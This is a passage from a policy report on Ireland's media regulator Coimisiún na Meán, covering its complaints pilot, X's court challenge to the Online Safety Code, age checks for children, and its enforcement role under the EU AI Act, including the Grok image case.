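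No figure for the number of children helped has been found either. Some secrecy about individual cases is right, but a total would not identify anyone. The regulator can also produce such numbers quickly. In February 2026 the Online Safety Commissioner, Niamh Hodnett, told a parliamentary committee that the contact centre had received 530 contacts since the start of the year, according to RTÉ's *Department not ruling out holding social media bosses liable*.

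The pilot's results matter because Irish politicians, when they created the regulator, left open whether people should be able to complain to it about a particular harmful post or whether it should deal only with platforms' systems. In 2022 an expert group found that individual complaints were feasible and recommended introducing them in phases, starting with content relating to children (MerrionStreet's *Expert group backs the feasibility of an individual complaints mechanism*). The group attached a condition, which the then minister explained to the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament: individual complaints would not work fully until the Online Safety Codes had made platforms' own complaint handling reliable.

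Ireland does not appear to have reached that point. Part B is less than eighteen months old, and the regulator opened its first investigation under the Code only in September 2026. This is a fair reason to delay a full scheme. It also makes the pilot more important, because the pilot is the only trial of the idea, and outsiders cannot judge whether to extend it unless the results are published.

The regulator is running a separate pilot for civil society organisations, but it will not fill the gap. Coimisiún na Meán's *Civil Society Organisations Guidance* (2026) limits the pilot to systemic issues and excludes complaints about individual items of content.

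### X's challenge to the Code

X asked the High Court to quash parts of the Code, accusing the regulator of "regulatory overreach". It argued that the regulator had gone further than the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows. The directive requires member states to regulate video-sharing platforms, and Ireland implemented it partly through the Code. X also argued that the Code conflicted with the DSA, another EU law, according to the news site Gript.

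The court dismissed the case on 29 July 2025, eight days after Part B took effect. It found that the Code stayed within the scope of the directive, that the directive and the DSA were meant to complement each other, and that the regulator had acted within its powers under Irish law. The regulator had sent the draft Code to the European Commission in 2024 under a procedure that lets the Commission and other member states object to national technical rules. None of them commented, which suggests that X's concerns were not widely shared, though it does not prove that the Code is lawful.

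In January 2026 Mr Justice Conleth Bradley, who had dismissed X's case, allowed the company to appeal to the Court of Appeal because the case raised points of law of "exceptional public importance". The appeal is narrower than X's original complaint. According to The Journal's *X granted permission to bring Court of Appeal case*, X is asking whether the regulator may require platforms to stop users from uploading or sharing certain videos, or may only require them to restrict who can see those videos.

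There was no hearing date at the time. The appeal was still pending in September, according to The Next Web's *Irish regulator probes X over age checks*, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The outcome will matter in other countries too because, as X points out, its base in Ireland means the Code applies to it across the EU.

If X wins its appeal, the ban on uploading harmful content would be the part of the Code most at risk. The duty to provide parental controls looks safer because it is in section 14, and the provisions X challenged, as listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Ireland*, are mainly in sections 12 and 13. At least part of the regulator's current investigation of X could therefore probably continue if the regulator lost.

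### Age checks

In their joint statement, the two regulators divide age assurance into three broad types: self-declaration, where users state their own age, and age estimation and age verification, which offer more certainty. WLR FM reports that Coimisiún na Meán does not consider self-declaration effective on its own under the Code. The two regulators also warn platforms not to use data protection as an excuse for weak safety measures, or safety as an excuse for weak data protection.

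X has been the main test of how firmly the regulator applies these rules:

- In June 2025, before Part B took effect, the regulator ordered X to supply information about its compliance by 22 July. It said that what X had provided so far was not enough to judge whether children were safe (Law Society Gazette's *CnaM wants compliance details from X* (2025)).
- In July it said publicly that it could see no evidence of the required age checks, and gave X until 25 July to comply, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM sets code-compliance deadline for X* (2025).
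- X replied that it had introduced age checks in Ireland, and the regulator began reviewing whether they were good enough, The Irish Post reported.
- On 8 September 2026 it opened a formal investigation.

The investigation began more than thirteen months after the deadline. In that time, the regulator faced a demand to explain its "unacceptable" decision not to investigate X under the Code (Irish Examiner's *Media watchdog asked to explain 'unacceptable' decision not to investigate X*). It had a reason to wait, because once X had introduced some checks, staff needed to find out whether they worked. But thirteen months is a long time to test one platform's age checks, particularly as the regulator had already warned that breaches could lead to large fines.

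Investigators will also examine whether X's parental controls have the minimum functions that the Code requires, and whether X draws users' attention to the controls and offers them to new users at sign-up, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Coimisiún na Meán Commences First Online Safety Code Investigation Into X*.

### A minimum age for social media

Age assurance under the Code restricts what children can see but does not set a minimum age for having an account. CyberSafeKids found that almost three-quarters of children aged eight to 12 were on social media, according to WLR FM's *Sexual content being pushed to 12 to 15 year olds*.

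The Irish government wants to go further, and in December 2025 it was working on its own way of setting age limits while it waited for the EU to agree on a ban or a common minimum age, according to The Irish Times' *Europe’s failure to agree online child protection laws a ‘collective shame’* (2025). In February 2026 an official told the parliamentary media committee that Ireland's planned digital wallet would include an age-verification tool. A pilot was due within months. The tool would be voluntary, and platforms could choose other ways to meet their obligations. The European Commission had released a blueprint for an EU age-verification app in July 2025 and was testing it with member states and platforms, according to Better Internet for Kids' *BIK Annual Report 2025* (2026).

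Three-quarters of people in one poll supported a restriction, The Journal reported. Organisations that work with families are more doubtful. Catherine Cross of the National Parents Council called bans "a blunt instrument", and the committee heard that they could push children towards "unregulated spaces" (The Irish Times' *Social media ban risks pushing children towards ‘unregulated spaces’, committee hears* (2026)). The Ombudsman for Children's Office asked what platforms would have to do to become safer while a ban was in place, and whether the government would assess the effect of its pilot on children's rights.

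Neither Coimisiún na Meán's Strategy Statement nor its 2026 work programme mentions a minimum age. When the regulator opened the investigation into X, its digital services commissioner, John Evans, said that children have a right to take part in the digital world as well as to be protected in it. His statement fits better with making platforms safer for children than with keeping children off them, but it does not amount to opposing an age limit. If politicians set one, platforms will need reliable age checks to apply it, and the regulator has not yet decided whether X's checks are good enough to keep children away from pornography.

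## Artificial intelligence in the plans, and the regulator's role under the EU AI Act

The Strategy Statement discusses artificial intelligence mainly as a change in how people make and receive media. Coimisiún na Meán expects AI to change how content is "produced, distributed and consumed", with benefits for users as well as risks. It also notes that generative AI tools are now available to the public as well as to professionals. The statement's only commitment on AI is to monitor developments and take them into account. It does not list the EU AI Act among the laws that the regulator enforces.

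In March 2025 the Irish government named eight public bodies to enforce the AI Act, but Coimisiún na Meán was not among them. In July, after the media regulator had published its strategy, the government agreed to add five more bodies, including the regulator.

In its 2026 work programme, Coimisiún na Meán lists three AI projects:

- It will plan and set up its functions under the "forthcoming" AI Act, then make them part of its existing regulatory work.
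- It will develop a public information campaign on online safety, including matters related to AI.
- It will work with the AI Advisory Council, a group of experts who advise the Irish government, to update its lists of online harms so that they cover harms related to AI.

Coimisiún na Meán already offers primary and secondary schools teaching materials on AI, according to its *Information for educators*, so the campaign will have existing material to build on.

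### The Irish law behind the "forthcoming" act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, so it was no longer forthcoming in March 2026. The regulator most likely meant the Irish law needed to enforce it. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a research paper for the Irish parliament, that companies' duties come from the EU regulation, while the Irish law provides the authorities, powers and penalties.

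Parliament had little time to examine the bill. The government published an outline in February 2026 and the bill itself in June. It scheduled the first main debate on the bill's 139 sections for 24 June, five days after the bill formally entered parliament. The committee that had held hearings on the outline had not yet published its report. The law came into operation on 31 July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), two days before authorities across the EU could begin enforcing many of the AI Act's rules.

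In September 2025 the Department of Enterprise (2025) welcomed Coimisiún na Meán as one of 15 newly designated authorities, but the regulations then in force covered only the first group, which did not include it. The department made further regulations for the additional bodies, with effect from 31 July 2026. Its summary of *SI No 405 of 2026 European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations* (2026) does not name them, but Coimisiún na Meán is almost certainly among them, because the government had planned the amendment for the five bodies it added in July 2025.

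### What the regulator can enforce

The clearest description of the regulator's role is a table in the Department of Enterprise's February outline of the bill, the *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The table lists Coimisiún na Meán as responsible for Article 50 of the AI Act and for "certain parts" of the list of prohibited practices. Both responsibilities cover only online platforms, audiovisual media services and radio.

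Article 50 is about transparency. People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Companies that provide generative AI tools must mark the output so that others can detect that it is AI-generated, and those who use the tools to make deepfakes must label them. The article also has rules on telling people about emotion recognition and about systems that categorise them by their biometric data.

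The department does not specify which prohibited practices the media regulator will handle. The bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities are the most relevant to media and platforms. Another authority, the Workplace Relations Commission, deals with emotion recognition at work.

An EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026. The dates are now as follows:

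| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | Since 2 February 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots, and labelling deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI output by the tool's provider | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems, and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Ban on AI tools that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
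| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems within regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

Coimisiún na Meán has a second role as one of nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights under the act. In this role, it can request the documents that companies must keep about high-risk systems, if it needs them for its own work. It will probably have little to request before December 2027, when companies' duties for the first of these systems begin.

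The regulator's officers can enter and search premises and seize documents. They can also issue notices requiring a company to correct a breach or stop an activity, according to Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026). To seek a fine, the regulator must refer the case to an adjudicator.

The February outline also included powers from the EU's general law on product checks. These would let an authority obtain an AI product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works. If a product posed a serious risk and nothing else would help, the authority could order a website to remove content referring to it. That would be unusual for a regulator that otherwise cannot order take-downs. The power would cover a page offering an app that undresses people in photos, for example, but not images made with the app.

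### Who does the rest

Ireland has divided the work of enforcing the act among existing regulators. The Data Protection Commission covers some of the prohibited practices and high-risk systems, the Central Bank covers financial services, and the communications regulator ComReg covers digital infrastructure. A new body, the AI Office of Ireland, coordinates them, gives them access to technical experts and forwards misdirected complaints. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) reports that the government at first intended the office to enforce part of the act itself, but dropped this from the bill.

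The division of work with the European Commission limits Coimisiún na Meán much more. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the prohibitions when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities deal with most of the remaining systems.

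This puts the AI tools of the very large platforms outside Coimisiún na Meán's control under the AI Act. The regulator still covers broadcasters, video-on-demand services, and smaller platforms that use another company's model. Its role under the Act is therefore much narrower than the term "online platforms" suggests.

### Posts, built-in tools and chatbots

Which law applies to AI content, and whether the Irish regulator can act, depends on where the AI is.

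| Case | Main law | Can Coimisiún na Meán act? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts AI content on a platform | DSA, plus the Online Safety Code for video | Yes, on the platform's systems, but it cannot order removal |
| A platform has its own AI tool | DSA for the platform, AI Act for the tool | Under the DSA, jointly with the Commission if the platform is very large. Under the AI Act, only on smaller platforms that use another company's model |
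| A stand-alone chatbot | AI Act, plus the DSA if the chatbot counts as a platform or search engine | Rarely under the AI Act. Under the DSA, if the provider has its EU base in Ireland |

For posted content, it makes little difference whether a person used AI. Sexual images of someone who did not consent are illegal in Ireland either way, and platforms must remove them when users report them. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, platforms and broadcasters that only pass on AI content are not "deployers" and need not label it, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels (McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*). A broadcaster that used AI to make a deepfake for its own programme would be a deployer, and Coimisiún na Meán could then enforce the labelling rule.

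Ordinary users are mostly outside the act too. The regulator's chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the act "bites not on the users of AI" but on those who develop and deploy it (RTÉ, *Media regulator suggests tougher laws for AI deepfakes*). If a private individual makes a deepfake and posts it, the only company with a duty to label or mark it may be the one that provided the AI tool.

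Stand-alone chatbots are the hardest case. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services with extra DSA duties (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine, with 159 million monthly users (Kitson, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán should have a part in supervising ChatGPT under the DSA, as it does with other very large services based in Ireland. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for ChatGPT because OpenAI also makes the model.

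If a small companion or therapy chatbot runs on another company's model, a national authority must enforce Article 50. But Coimisiún na Meán's remit covers only platforms, audiovisual services and radio, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not obviously any of these. The February table does not assign Article 50 to any other sectoral authority. The enterprise minister is also an authority under the act and may be the fallback, but a user with a complaint would have trouble working that out.

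### The Grok images

In early 2026, people used Grok, the AI tool built into X, to generate sexualised images of adults and children. This fell under two of the three cases, because the platform's own tool made the images and users then posted them.

X has its EU base in Ireland, but the European Commission investigated whether it had met its DSA duties to remove such material and reduce the risk of it appearing. Coimisiún na Meán had a supporting role, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026). The Online Safety Code was not an obvious alternative because it mainly covers video. In mid-February Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced its own inquiry into X.

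The Commission's investigation is probably one of the four that Coimisiún na Meán was helping with in September 2026. If so, it was still open more than six months after the scandal.

The AI Act was of little use at the time because enforcement of its prohibitions had not begun and it did not yet ban tools of this kind. Godfrey told the committee on 24 February that using AI to make these images was a crime in Ireland, but deploying a system that could make them was not. He said that online safety had started to improve, but not enough, and that new AI-related harms had emerged (The Irish Times' *Changes to make online world safer have ‘not been sufficient’* (2026)). The committee had also invited X, OpenAI and Microsoft, but all three declined.

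One of the two changes Godfrey suggested to the AI Act was a ban on deploying systems that can produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. EU negotiators agreed on a similar ban in May, and companies had to comply by 2 December. It is not clear whether his suggestion influenced the negotiators.

His other idea was to treat more chatbots and generative AI tools, such as AI therapists, as high-risk systems. The main changes that Lynch and Davis describe do not include this. Instead, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the idea would not affect any chatbot before December 2027, even if legislators accepted it now.

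If the same thing happened on X today, the new ban would apply, but the Commission's AI Office would enforce it. Coimisiún na Meán could lead enforcement only against a smaller platform with a similar tool. Even that is uncertain, because the EU had not yet agreed on this ban when the Irish government proposed which prohibited practices the regulator would police.

### The list of harms

The project with the AI Advisory Council could be useful because a regulator needs categories to record what people complain about, compare platforms and decide where to send its supervisors. If a caller reports a sexual deepfake and staff record it only as an intimate image, nobody can count how many cases involved AI. A revised list could fix this by adding a label for AI to the existing categories.

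Some harms would probably need new categories. For example, a chatbot encouraging a teenager to stop eating does not fit easily into a list designed for posts by other users. Recording such cases would also show how often people contact Coimisiún na Meán about services it cannot regulate, which would be good evidence for a change in the law.

The list would not itself give companies new duties or make any content illegal. The regulator planned the work for 2026 but did not say in the programme whether it would publish the list. Publication would help because researchers and other regulators could use the same categories.

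### Staff and money for AI

Coimisiún na Meán gives no staff numbers or budget for AI in its 2026 programme. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. Godfrey and the data protection commissioner, Des Hogan, told the February hearing that technical experts are hard to recruit because private companies compete for them. The AI Office of Ireland's pool of experts should help, though 15 authorities may want to use it.

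The government's February outline included a levy to fund the authorities' AI work. The June bill may not include the levy, since it lacks the outline's separate part on funding.

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, another of the nine rights bodies, also warned that the proposed system was "inadequately resourced" (IHREC's *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity*). Parliament's AI committee recommended more funding for all nine bodies, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

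Ireland also has to report to the European Commission on the funding and staffing of its AI authorities. Coimisiún na Meán will therefore have to work out what it spends on AI, and it could publish the figure in its annual report.
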